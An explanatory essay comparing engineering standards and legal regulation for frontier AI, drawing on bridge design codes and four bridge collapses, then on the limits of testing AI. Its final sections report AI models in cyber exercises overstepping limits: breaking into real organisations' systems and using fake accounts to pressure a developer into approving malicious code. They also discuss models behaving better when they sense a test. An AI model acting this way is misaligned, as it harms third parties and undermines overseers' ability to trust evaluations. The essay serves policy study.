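# Engineering standards or legal regulation: which better secures the safety of advanced AI?

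## What is the difference between an engineering standard and a legal regulation?

An engineering standard is a published technical specification or procedure that experts or firms agree on. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a court makes it binding. A regulation is a requirement that a legislature or public agency sets and backs with legal penalties. Many manufactured goods are subject to both. Artificial intelligence is now coming under both as well, and companies, governments and researchers disagree about which to rely on more.

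The dispute centres on frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines this as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems. AI Safety Fundamentals (2023), a teaching programme, sorts the severe risks into misuse and misalignment. Misuse can involve using a model to help acquire a biological weapon or attack computer networks. A misaligned system has tendencies its developers did not intend, such as deceiving people or resisting human control. A dangerous model may be hard to contain after training, because it is easy to copy and may be stolen. This matters for the choice of instrument, because some instruments take effect only after something has gone wrong.

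### Who writes, who obeys, and what follows a breach

Standards bodies write most engineering standards, drafting them by consensus among their members. Examples include ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), ASME (the American Society of Mechanical Engineers) and the paired European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which is US government policy on the use of private standards, sets conditions for a consensus body. Interested parties must be able to take part, and no single interest may dominate. Members must get notice of meetings, time to study drafts and a way to appeal. Decisions require general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. These conditions concern only procedure, so a body could meet them all and still agree on a weak standard.

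*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out that some standards bodies are consortia made up mostly of companies, while others include academics and civil society groups. A single firm's product can also become a de facto standard because so many people use it, as Nvidia's CUDA software did for training AI models.

Regulations usually come in two layers. A legislature passes a law with high-level rules, and an agency then settles the details and enforces them.

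Compliance with a legal regulation is mandatory, while compliance with an engineering standard is voluntary. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade makes this distinction between a "technical regulation" and a "standard". Suppliers can still face pressure to comply with a standard. Mueller and Yoo attribute the adoption of standards mainly to market forces, and governments can make compliance a condition of their contracts. A supplier has little real choice if its largest customer insists on a certificate.

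Breaching a regulation also has different consequences from departing from a standard. According to the Lao Trade Portal's *Technical Regulations*, a guide for traders, an imported product that fails a technical regulation is barred from the market, while one that fails only a standard is allowed in. Regulators can also act against goods already on sale. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the tools of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency responsible for household goods: civil and criminal penalties, surveillance of shops and imports, and a recall system. A firm that departs from a purely voluntary standard normally risks losing a certificate or a customer, and perhaps being sued.

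### How anyone checks

Conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or an outsider, that a product or organisation meets a standard. The same process is used to check compliance with regulations. In Carnahan and Phelps's breakdown, someone first tests, inspects or audits the product or organisation, and someone then reviews the evidence and issues a statement that it meets the requirements. In many schemes, later checks, called surveillance, confirm that the statement still holds.

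A supplier can vouch for its own product in a supplier's declaration of conformity, or an independent body can certify it. Accreditation tests whether the certifiers and laboratories are competent. Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little damage, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can take the bad product off the market. A stolen frontier model with dangerous capabilities would be a poor fit because it could do great damage and would be hard to withdraw.

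Private firms can check compliance with public rules. The US Federal Communications Commission, for instance, leaves the certification of radio transmitters to approved private firms, but requires them to retest samples of certified devices and report every year. A certificate covers only what the underlying standard covers. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, if the standard for a coffee pot deals only with the electrical safety of the cord, passing doesn't show that the heating element is safe.

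### Four kinds of standard

A process standard (also called a management standard) sets out how an organisation must manage a risk, without specifying the result. Under ISO 22000, a process standard for food safety, an auditor checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but does not apply a maximum bacteria count to products such as sausages.

A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the maker choose how to reach it. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Helmets*, a helmet fails if any sample's peak acceleration exceeds 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity) in the impact tests. The maker may use any foam or shell that keeps the peak within that limit.

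Test-method standards specify how to measure. The Commission's *What is the purpose of the requirements for bicycle helmets?* describes a test of a helmet's straps in which a technician raises a weight two feet, drops it onto an anvil and measures how far the straps stretched. The pass mark, that the straps must hold and stretch no more than 30 millimetres, is a performance requirement. Without the agreed drop, two laboratories could apply that pass mark to the same helmet and reach opposite verdicts.

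A prescriptive standard specifies the design. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe that must be copper, with a given gauge and diameter. A manufacturer cannot switch to stainless steel, no matter how well it performs. A performance standard for the same pipe would specify the pressure it must withstand.

US policy favours performance standards where feasible because they leave room for better designs. However, these standards require someone to measure the result, which is difficult for AI. In January 2026, a report published by NIST (2026) still listed testing methods and metrics among the areas where others had called AI standards urgently needed. Process standards do not depend on such measurements. An AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) classes as a management-system standard.

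Within any of these kinds of standard, the wording affects whether a company can fail to comply. Standards bodies publish both requirements and guidelines. *Role of standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains that requirements are the passages with "shall" and "shall not". A company can hardly fail to comply with a guideline, because it is only advice.

### Two other meanings of "standard"

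Lawyers often use "standard" to mean something close to the opposite of an engineering standard. In legal theory, a standard is a vaguely worded duty, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and a rule is a precise one, such as a limit of 55 miles per hour. The 300 g limit for helmets is a rule in this sense. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* takes its title from this contrast. Schuett and colleagues discuss the same choice for AI but call the two options principles and rules. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might oblige developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol.

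American agencies add to the confusion by calling some of their binding regulations "safety standards". The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998), for example, is a regulation. The Commission warns firms in its *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* that a helmet that fails any part of the regulation violates federal law. Here, "standard" on its own means the engineering document, which may or may not be legally binding.

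### Authorship and legal force

The helmet rule shows why that question is separate. The Commission derived its requirements from existing voluntary standards, making largely the same content compulsory. Industry and government each write both voluntary and compulsory rules.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Is it binding? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The company | No, unless a law or contract holds the company to it | A frontier safety framework, in which an AI developer links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards |
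| Consensus standard | A standards body | No, unless a law, contract or court makes it so | ISO 22000 on food safety management |
| Voluntary government guidance | A public agency | No | ENERGY STAR, the US label for energy-efficient products |
| Statute, with the agency rules under it | A legislature and its agencies | Yes | The US rule on bicycle helmets |
| Private standard that a law makes binding | A standards body; a legislature or agency then adopts it | Yes | ASTM F963 on toy safety |

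Voluntary schemes can be demanding. No manufacturer has to join ENERGY STAR, for example, but the agency that runs it relies on independent certification of the products that carry the label.

### How a private standard becomes law

The last row of the table depends on incorporation by reference, in which a law adopts a named standard and so makes it binding. The Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) states that material a US agency incorporates in this way has "the force and effect of law", as if the agency had printed it in full among its regulations. According to the Federal Register, the main purpose is to make privately developed technical standards enforceable.

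An engineering standard can become a legal requirement, as one did for toys. Engineers at ASTM, a private standards body, wrote a toy specification called F963, and Congress made it mandatory in 2008, as the Commission recounts in *Toy Safety*. The mandate excluded some sections, such as the one on flammability, because they repeated rules that the government already enforced. The Commission, a federal agency, requires independent laboratories to test children's products, and it punishes violations. Bridge design codes can become legally binding in a similar way.

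American regulators normally work this way. A 1995 statute directs federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of ones written specially for government, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. The exception is fairly wide, since the Office of Management and Budget counts a standard as impractical if it is inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purposes. The Office also asks agencies to consider how much protection a standard gives the public before they adopt it. An agency that uses a government-only standard instead must report its reasons. European law links standards to regulation more loosely, through the presumption of conformity, under which a firm that meets an officially cited standard counts as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise.

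One drawback of incorporating a standard into law by reference is that later revisions are not included automatically. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *1 C.F.R. Part 51*, incorporation covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved, so engineers may revise their standard while the law still refers to the old version. Congress foresaw this problem for toys and created a procedure for adopting revisions, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission used in its *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) to adopt the 2023 edition. Without such a procedure, a standard for a technology that changes every few months could be out of date soon after it became law.

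The other drawback is that standards bodies hold copyright in their documents, and the public must generally pay for a copy, according to the Federal Register. Many bodies now offer free read-only versions online, but a citizen may still have to pay a private organisation for a usable copy of a rule that carries the force of law.

### Standards in court

A standard can also acquire legal weight without a legislature. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and either side may cite published standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. American courts generally treat such evidence as relevant but not decisive. The classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned an unwritten custom of the trade. Two tugs that had no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios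 at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a company that follows its industry's published standard can still be found negligent.

Breaching a safety statute is more dangerous for a defendant, because in many American states the breach alone can establish negligence. But lawsuits of either sort offer limited protection against the worst outcomes. AI Safety Fundamentals points out that a company pays only after the damage has happened, and can pay no more than it has. The threat of a judgment may still make developers more careful beforehand.

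### Five tests of "better"

Whether standards or regulation work better depends on what we want from them. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, describe an ideal system for AI that would answer to voters, draw on experts, give specific guidance, respond quickly to change and enforce its rules at low cost. They concede that no real system could do all of this, because these goals conflict. Democratic procedure takes time, and detailed specifications go out of date soonest. They therefore propose comparing institutions as they actually exist, which is fair as long as both standards and regulation are judged that way.

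This comparison uses tests close to theirs. Strictness is whether a developer that followed every rule would have made its system safer, or would only have met requirements that miss the main hazard. Compliance depends on who does the checking and on the consequences of a breach. Pace is whether the rules can change as the technology does. Accountability concerns who answers for the content of the rules, and whether the people they are meant to protect can read them, object to them and get them changed.

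The remaining test is reach, meaning which developers the rules cover. A voluntary standard covers only the firms that adopt it, and these may not be the ones that most need it. A national law also covers unwilling firms, but is hard to enforce abroad. Either may miss newcomers if it applies only to the largest developers. AI Safety Fundamentals notes that training methods and hardware keep getting more efficient, so a much smaller company may be able to afford to build a model that only a rich one could a few years earlier.

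## What makes bridges safe, the engineers' code or the law?

A bridge design code is an engineering standard for working out how strong each part of a bridge must be. Some people argue that engineers made bridges safe by agreeing on good standards, not by obeying regulators, and that AI developers could do the same. Engineers do write the American code. But the people who vote on it represent state governments, a federal regulation makes it binding on major roads, and other laws govern who may design a bridge and how often inspectors must check it. Four collapses, one of them in Canada, give some idea of what the code and the laws each contribute.

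### How the code works

Before 1970, American designers relied on allowable stress design, according to Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a manual from California's transportation department. They calculated the stress that the expected loads would put on each part and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the metal would deform permanently. For one Minneapolis bridge of the 1960s, that fraction was at most 55%. A single margin had to cover every kind of uncertainty, even though an engineer can predict the weight of a concrete deck far better than the traffic that will cross it decades later.

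The current method, load and resistance factor design, has separate margins for separate uncertainties. Its basic rule is:

φR ≥ Σ γᵢQᵢ

R is the calculated strength of a part. The resistance factor φ, which is usually 1 or a little less, allows for weak materials and imprecise formulas. Each Q is the effect of one load, such as the bridge's own weight, and a load factor γ enlarges it. The reduced strength must be at least as great as the sum of the enlarged loads. (The full rule has one more multiplier, for matters such as the bridge's importance, which this example sets to 1.)

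Suppose the weight of a bridge puts a bending moment of 1,000 kilonewton-metres (kN·m) on a girder, and traffic adds 800 kN·m. Engineers call these the dead load and the live load. For ordinary traffic the code's factors are 1.25 for the dead load and 1.75 for the live load, so the girder must resist:

1.25 × 1,000 + 1.75 × 800 = 1,250 + 1,400 = 2,650 kN·m

The loads themselves add up to 1,800 kN·m, so the factors raise the requirement by 47%. Traffic is the smaller load but accounts for more than half of the requirement, because it is harder to predict. If φ were 0.9, the girder's calculated strength would have to be about 2,945 kN·m, since 90% of that is 2,650.

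The code writers chose these factors to reach a target value of a measure called the reliability index. Girders vary in strength and loads vary in size, so the margin between them varies too. The index is the average margin divided by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the margin varies. Suppose girders of a certain design have an average strength of 3,200 kN·m with a standard deviation of 320, and the heaviest load in the bridge's lifetime averages 1,800 with a standard deviation of 240. The average margin is 1,400. If strength and load vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is √(320² + 240²) = 400, and the index is 1,400 ÷ 400 = 3.5.

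The code also targets an index of 3.5. If the margin follows a bell curve, this means that the load will exceed the strength in about 2 cases in 10,000. AASHTO (2010), the association that publishes the code, applies this probability to a design life of 75 years, or 2.7 in a million for any one year. According to Nowak and Iatsko's *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, the code writers first set the load factors, placing each enlarged load about two standard deviations from the average, and then calculated resistance factors that brought the index close to the target. The factors in the 2014 edition were still based on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s.

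The figure of 2 in 10,000 applies to the failure of a single part, not the collapse of a whole bridge. According to a column in the bridge magazine ASPIRE (2008), when one girder of several starts to give way, the deck can pass its load to the neighbouring girders, so the bridge as a whole is safer than any one of them. A bridge with no spare path for the load lacks this protection. The figure also leaves out the chance that someone forgot a calculation, or that the bridge will fail in a way nobody has thought of.

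### Who writes the code and who makes it binding

The voting members of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) represent the transportation departments of the states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, according to *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. So the "engineers' code" comes from engineers in public service, whose departments own many of the bridges and are accountable when they fall. This is rather different from manufacturers agreeing on a standard for their own products.

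A federal regulation, *Design Standards for Highways*, then adopts the code by reference. It requires new and rebuilt bridges on the National Highway System (the interstates and other major roads) to follow AASHTO's design specifications, regardless of who pays for the work. Projects elsewhere follow the state's own laws and standards, even if they receive federal money. Federal officials can approve exceptions, for example to let a state try an experimental feature.

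The regulation lags behind the engineers' code. It names the eighth edition of the specifications, from 2017, and the government last updated its list of adopted standards in January 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). AASHTO had reached its tenth edition by 2024. In the memo *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards*, Burrows (2026), the Federal Highway Administration's head of bridges, told the agency's field offices that designers may use the tenth edition but that the eighth remains compulsory. This limits the damage done by the delay, because designers can work to the latest knowledge, although they only have to meet the 2017 text.

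State law governs the people who design bridges. Each state licenses its professional engineers, and a licensed engineer stamps the plans to certify that the calculations are appropriate, complete and accurate. The NTSB found that highway agencies contract complex projects out to design firms because they lack the resources to do the work themselves, and that they rely heavily on the stamp when the plans come back for the same reason.

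Once a bridge is open, its owner must inspect it under the National Bridge Inspection Standards. Despite their name, these are a federal regulation, dating from 1971. They set inspectors' qualifications, the form of their reports and the maximum time between inspections. In 2007 the limit was 24 months for routine inspections and 60 months for underwater ones. The regulation also adopts an AASHTO manual on evaluating bridges, so the engineers' guidance is binding here too.

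### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

Much of this system did not exist when the Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River, half built, on 29 August 1907. It would have had the longest cantilever span in the world. In *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, Griggs puts the death toll at 75, all workers on the bridge.

Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer for the Quebec Bridge, had rewritten the specifications, raising the limit on stress in the steel from the usual 16,000 pounds per square inch to between 21,000 and 24,000. He also had the main span lengthened from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, but the contractor's designer did not increase the estimated weight to match. By the time the builders noticed, they could not have corrected the mistake without taking the bridge apart. Cooper calculated that the extra weight would raise the stresses by about 7% and decided this was not fatal. The lower chords,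 large steel members that carried compression near the main pier, then buckled.

The Canadian government appointed a Royal Commission of three engineers to investigate. Its *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and the contractor's designer, and ruled out neglect of duty or a wish to save money. It also found that nobody yet knew enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, though a safe one could be built with much more metal. No one had done the experiments that might have supplied this knowledge.

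The law already required the government to approve the plans. In July 1903 the government's chief railway engineer, Collingwood Schreiber, proposed hiring a bridge specialist to examine each drawing and correct it if necessary. Cooper protested: "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." He then went to Ottawa to see Schreiber, and within weeks the government issued a new order that left the specialist out. Plans still went to Schreiber for approval, but the specifications were now effectively Cooper's. The government had the legal power to reject a bad design throughout, but it lacked an independent expert to use that power.

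There were warnings on site as well. An inspector, Norman McLure, measured part of one chord at three quarters of an inch out of line, and a little over a week later found it 2¼ inches out. The companies spent much of August arguing about whether the bend had been there from the start. On the day of the collapse, Cooper finally sent a telegram to stop work. It reached the contractor's office at 1:15 p.m., a few hours before the bridge fell. The Royal Commission thought that nothing done in the last two days could have saved the structure, but that better judgment might have saved the workers.

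Griggs concludes that major works need a real review by other engineers, and inspectors with authority. The profession also organised itself. In *The Quebec Bridge collapse*, Brady says one consequence was the founding of the American Institute of Steel Construction, which writes design standards for steel structures. Another collapse, in 1916, during the second attempt to build the bridge, killed 13 more people.

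### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a fairly light wind on 7 November 1940. The Bridge Failure Database's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge* records no deaths or injuries.

The deck was unusually slender, with stiffening girders 8 feet deep, only 1/350 of the length of the main span. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, an account by the Washington State Department of Transportation, explains the collapse in stages. First a band holding one of the main cables slipped, and the deck, which had been moving up and down, began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow around the deck in a way that produced more twisting, a process engineers call torsional flutter. They still disagree about some of the details.

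Three leading engineers who investigated for the federal government found that the bridge was "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that designers of such bridges usually considered (Griggs, 2022). Those forces included the steady push of the wind but not its ability to set the deck moving. According to the WSDOT, the design fully met the accepted theory of its time. A law requiring the designer to follow that theory would therefore have produced the same bridge.

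Engineers had once known that wind could destroy suspension bridges. A few months after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a history of earlier suspension bridges that wind had damaged or destroyed. The last major failure in that history was in 1889, and a generation of designers had since forgotten the problem. The state also had an earlier design for Tacoma Narrows with a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, and bridge engineers who have studied that design believe the bridge would still be standing if it had been built that way. Only a handful of people designed large suspension bridges in the 1930s, and they all overlooked the danger from wind. A regulator would probably have had to ask them for advice.

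As a remedy, the investigators called for engineers to test models of long suspension bridges in wind tunnels, and such tests are now common.

### The Silver Bridge, 1967

The Silver Bridge, which carried a highway over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, collapsed during the evening traffic on 15 December 1967. According to the NTSB's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, 46 people died and nine were injured.

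The Silver Bridge hung from chains of long steel bars with an eye at each end, instead of the wire cables that most suspension bridges use. The builders chose this design because the bid was lower, according to the West Virginia Department of Transportation's *Silver Bridge*. Each link had only two bars. Over 40 years, corrosion and stress together had opened a small crack in the eye of one bar. When that bar broke, the other bar in the link slipped off the connecting pin, and the whole suspended structure fell within about a minute.

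When the engineers designed the bridge in 1927, nobody knew that this kind of cracking could occur in such steel in ordinary country air. Inspectors could not have found the crack later without taking apart the joint that hid it. The state had inspected the bridge twice that summer, and a maintenance engineer had visited nine days before the collapse.

The federal government nevertheless responded with inspections. The NTSB's recommendations prompted the National Bridge Inspection Standards of 1971, the first nationwide rules for inspecting bridges. The NTSB also asked for a way to apply federal bridge safety standards to all highway bridges, of which 165,000 were then on the federal system and 398,000 were off it.

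Engineers also changed their designs. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Silver Bridge Collapse and Creation of National Bridge Inspections Standards* reports that it became normal practice to build in spare paths for the load and to keep important parts where an inspector can see them. These changes dealt with the cause of the disaster more directly than the inspection rules did, but an engineering standard for new bridges does little for old ones. A public authority had to close the Silver Bridge's twin, 75 miles upstream, while investigators worked out why the Silver Bridge had collapsed.

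Regulators learned from accidents much as the engineers did, and no earlier, so the inspection rules grew piece by piece after later disasters. In 1983 a span of the Mianus River bridge in Connecticut fell and killed three people, after routine inspections had missed a part that corrosion had pushed out of place. The Federal Highway Administration then developed special inspections for steel members whose failure could bring down a bridge. Collapses in New York in 1987 and Tennessee in 1989, which killed 18 people between them, led to a full programme of underwater inspection.

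### The I-35W bridge, 2007

The I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. This collapse is the most useful of the four for comparing the code with the law, because both were in place and the engineering was well understood.

The bridge was a steel truss, a frame of straight members joined by flat metal plates called gusset plates, some of which were much too thin. The NTSB concluded that the design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel, had never done all the necessary calculations for the plates in the main trusses. The firm knew how to do them, since it had done them for the smaller trusses under the floor. The plates held for 40 years while the state thickened the deck and enlarged the barriers. On the day of the collapse, contractors had piled sand, gravel and equipment above the weakest point. This added only about 3% to the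 bridge's weight but accounted for 11% of the load in the diagonal member where the failure began. Plates that met the AASHTO code of the 1960s would have carried all this weight safely.

The mistake got past a long series of checks. The firm's reviewers checked the calculations in front of them, but had no procedure for noticing that some were missing. State and federal officials studied parts of the design closely and had the firm change a type of steel and the rivet pattern, but they did not normally check gusset plates. After the bridge opened, Minnesota inspected it every year, more often than the law required. Inspectors rated it "structurally deficient" for 16 years running because of rust, poor welds and other defects unrelated to the collapse. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that the faulty plates had bowed. A state engineer had reportedly seen the bowing but believed it dated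 from construction, and no inspection report mentions it.

The engineers' own guidance also had a gap. Owners recalculate how much load a bridge can carry when they add weight to it, and Minnesota did so twice. AASHTO's instructions for these calculations left out gusset plates, as did the usual software, because engineers assumed the plates were stronger than the members they joined.

Errors of this sort also occurred outside Minnesota. The NTSB asked 14 state transportation departments about their reviews, and ten admitted approving designs that later proved deficient. Builders discovered most of the errors during construction.

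Minnesota began to require an independent review of every major bridge designed by a consultant, and a load calculation before any new bridge opens. In March 2008 the state closed a bridge in St Cloud that had distorted plates. The Federal Highway Administration "strongly encouraged" owners to check their gusset plates. The NTSB wanted a firmer requirement, so it asked AASHTO to add the check to its evaluation manual. Because the inspection regulation adopted that manual by reference, the new provision would have "the force of a regulation". But AASHTO had just replaced the manual, and the regulation still cited the old one.

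### What the engineers and the law each supplied

| Collapse | Would following the accepted design rules have prevented it? | Would inspection have prevented it? | What might have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1907 | Possibly, as the usual stress limits called for more steel | No, but it could have saved the workers | An independent check of the design |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | No | No | Wind-tunnel tests |
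| Silver Bridge, 1967 | No | No, because the joint hid the crack | A spare path for the load |
| I-35W, 2007 | Yes | Not as inspectors then worked | A second engineer looking for missing calculations |

Engineers supplied the technical knowledge in every case. A legislature could not have worked out a load factor of 1.75 or, in 1940, required protection against a danger that the leading designers had forgotten. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented the collapses of Tacoma Narrows and the Silver Bridge.

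The problem at Quebec and Minneapolis was that nobody competent checked the work. The law can help most with checking, although it failed to both times. Without a legal requirement, an owner who trusts the designer has little reason to hire a second engineer, since checking costs money and may offend the first, as it did Cooper. The law also gives someone the duty to keep inspecting a bridge for decades after its designers have moved on, and the power to close it. Public investigations have been just as important, because engineers elsewhere could learn from published findings that a private owner or insurer might have preferred to keep quiet.

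This evidence cannot show how much of bridges' safety comes from the code and how much from the law. It consists of four famous failures and omits bridges that stayed up because an inspector noticed a crack, which do not get accident reports. It also does not compare similar bridges built to the same code with and without legal backing. The law may well matter least for the state departments that write the code, since they would probably follow it anyway, and most for owners under pressure to cut costs.

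Public officials write the American bridge standard. Regulations require engineers to follow it on major roads and require the finished bridges to be inspected, so "standards, not regulation" is a poor description of how bridges became safe. The example better supports the narrower claim that lawmakers should leave the technical content to engineers, as American bridge law mostly does.

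## Does the comparison with bridges hold for advanced AI?

People who want stricter rules for AI companies often compare these companies with other engineers. Pete Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, begins with the stamp that makes a structural engineer personally responsible if a building falls down because of its design. A software engineer can release code that kills hundreds of people without facing similar accountability. California began to require licences for civil engineers only after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. Warden, a software engineer, expects society to hold programmers to account too, and wants them to propose rules before outsiders do. Despite the title, most of the essay's proposals are voluntary, such as professional accreditation and a norm that every project has one owner who can veto unsafe decisions.

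Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, prefers to compare AI with aviation and nuclear power. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, credit those industries' success to governments that delegated oversight to an expert agency. They concede that deep learning differs greatly from earlier technologies, because a system's behaviour emerges from training instead of design, and nobody can directly analyse, specify or audit it as engineers did with those technologies. They would still give oversight to an expert agency. A summary from Russell's research centre, CHAI (*When Code Isn't Law*, 2024), lists the powers they propose, including licensing, compulsory disclosures about training data, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified.

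Both arguments rely on institutions from engineering, where one person is responsible for a design and an agency can reject it. These institutions work for bridges because a second engineer can repeat the first one's calculations. How well they would work for AI depends on whether anyone could check a model's safety in the same way.

### Loads, materials and site

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers establish the safety of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They first describe the system's environment and what the system must do in it. They look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work and verify that the finished product meets the requirements. Finally, they assemble the argument that the system is safe, so that someone else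 can challenge it.

The early steps, including setting the requirements, are the hardest, even for aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify the product against its requirements. The faults were in the requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

A bridge designer knows roughly what the bridge will carry, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether customers will use it to draft letters or to control a chemical plant. Whoever builds the application therefore has to take the early steps in making it safe. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the US aviation regulator certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft, because the hazards depend on what the software controls. A safety certificate for an AI model alone would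 not cover the hazards that depend on its use. Some dangers, however, come from the model itself whatever the application, such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

Engineers can handle an uncertain environment by agreeing on a design-basis event, the worst event that a design must survive, such as the largest credible tsunami. AI companies did something similar when they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to guard against catastrophic misuse, but Bloomfield and Rushby complain that nobody explained how the companies chose those hazards. Bridge engineers have also missed an important load, as when wind brought down the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. But they could then add that load to their tests, and most new bridges face much the same loads as old ones.

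The comparison holds less well for materials. Steel varies in strength, but engineers have measured by how much, and they know how a girder carries a load. No one has comparable knowledge of how a trained model produces its behaviour. Developers therefore rely on black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, such as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such methods "deliver very low confidence".

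One recommendation is to put a simpler component, a guard, around the part that nobody fully understands. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling everything inside the core. A guard for an AI system would likewise check each action and block the dangerous ones. This works where checking an answer is easier than producing it. It is less reassuring if only another model can check a model's work, and engineers understand that model no better.

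Bridges also stay in one place. Warden points out that authorities can easily watch a construction site, while people can write code in any country and deploy it worldwide. The design of a skyscraper is mostly settled before building starts, but software designs keep changing. The point about location applies less to frontier AI than to software in general, because only a few well-known companies can currently afford to train the largest models, but it applies fully once a model has been stolen or published for anyone to download.

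### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

Unlike the wind and traffic that a bridge must withstand, people who want to misuse an AI model search for its weaknesses, and they can tell others which prompts worked. The nuclear industry plans for attackers by defining a design-basis threat, an agreed description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist. AI developers could do the same, but they would need to revise the description often because attackers' methods will change as models and safeguards do.

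Unlike a steel sample, an AI model may also pick up signs that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, faced this uncertainty after a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

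Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. If they were more aware, the improvement would be poor evidence of how they behave outside tests.

### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose a system fails on a fraction r of occasions. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system failing at rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

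(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r). The top of this fraction is about −3, and when r is small the bottom is very close to −r. So:

n ≈ 3/r

A tester therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, and about 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. Even if all 43 of AISI's runs had been clean, they would only have shown that the model misbehaved in fewer than about 7% of such runs.

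For the most dangerous failures of an aircraft, engineers aim for a probability below one in a billion per hour. To show this by testing alone, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flying by a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Engineers also calculated the bridge code's target of about 2 failures in 10,000, rather than watching 15,000 girders for 75 years. AI developers can run far more tests than bridge builders can, but they have no formula for such a calculation.

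For short tasks, 3 million trials would be feasible. The difficulty lies in the assumptions behind the calculation, and AI systems strain all of them:

- The trials must be independent. Three million rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial, and every copy of a model has the same flaws.
- They must resemble real use. An attacker chooses the requests most likely to succeed, so a rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't apply to attacks.
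- The system must stay the same. When a developer retrains a model, the earlier trials no longer count in full.
- The system must behave the same way in tests as in use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.
- Someone must notice every failure.

Anthropic had trouble with the last of these in 2026. It searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where a model had reached the open internet, and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, not knowing that a configuration error had connected it.

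A failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a model that answers 100 million requests a day, because it would still fail 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are wrong dates, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon. Testers also can't safely estimate the rate of a catastrophe by letting it happen in trials, so they have to look for milder signs and infer the risk from those.

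### Must the science come first?

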